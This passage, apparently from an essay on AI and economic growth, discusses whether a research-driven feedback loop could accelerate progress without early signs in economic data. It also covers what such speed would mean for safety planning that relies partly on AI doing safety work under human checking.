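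Nordhaus's tests are not a strong reason to drop the assumption. A co-author of the growth survey has extended Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 and found that its conclusions still hold. But Trammell and Korinek point out that an explosion that begins in research would give little warning in economic data, so the lack of signs in that data cannot rule one out. A feedback loop inside a few laboratories could be far advanced while capital's share of income had hardly moved.

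Shah and colleagues conclude that if progress speeds up sharply, people may have too little time to notice and fix new problems, so AI may have to do more of the safety work itself. This makes it more important that people can check the AI doing this work.

They also assume that progress is continuous, which is compatible with a runaway loop. Continuity here means that capabilities do not jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually, but it does not limit how fast those inputs grow. Suppose each new level of ability takes ten times as much research effort as the last. If effort doubles every year, the next level is a little over three years away, and if it doubles every month, it is a little over three months away. Developers could test their methods at the same levels in both cases, but in the second they would have about a twelfth of the time.

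A safety plan can use the theory in this way without deciding between Acemoglu and Davidson. For a growth forecast, the probability of a feedback loop matters as much as its size. Shah and colleagues need only find the loop plausible, because they have to prepare for severe harm before there is clear evidence that it is coming. But if the loop is weak, their approach may mean that AI is given safety work that people would still have had time to do themselves.
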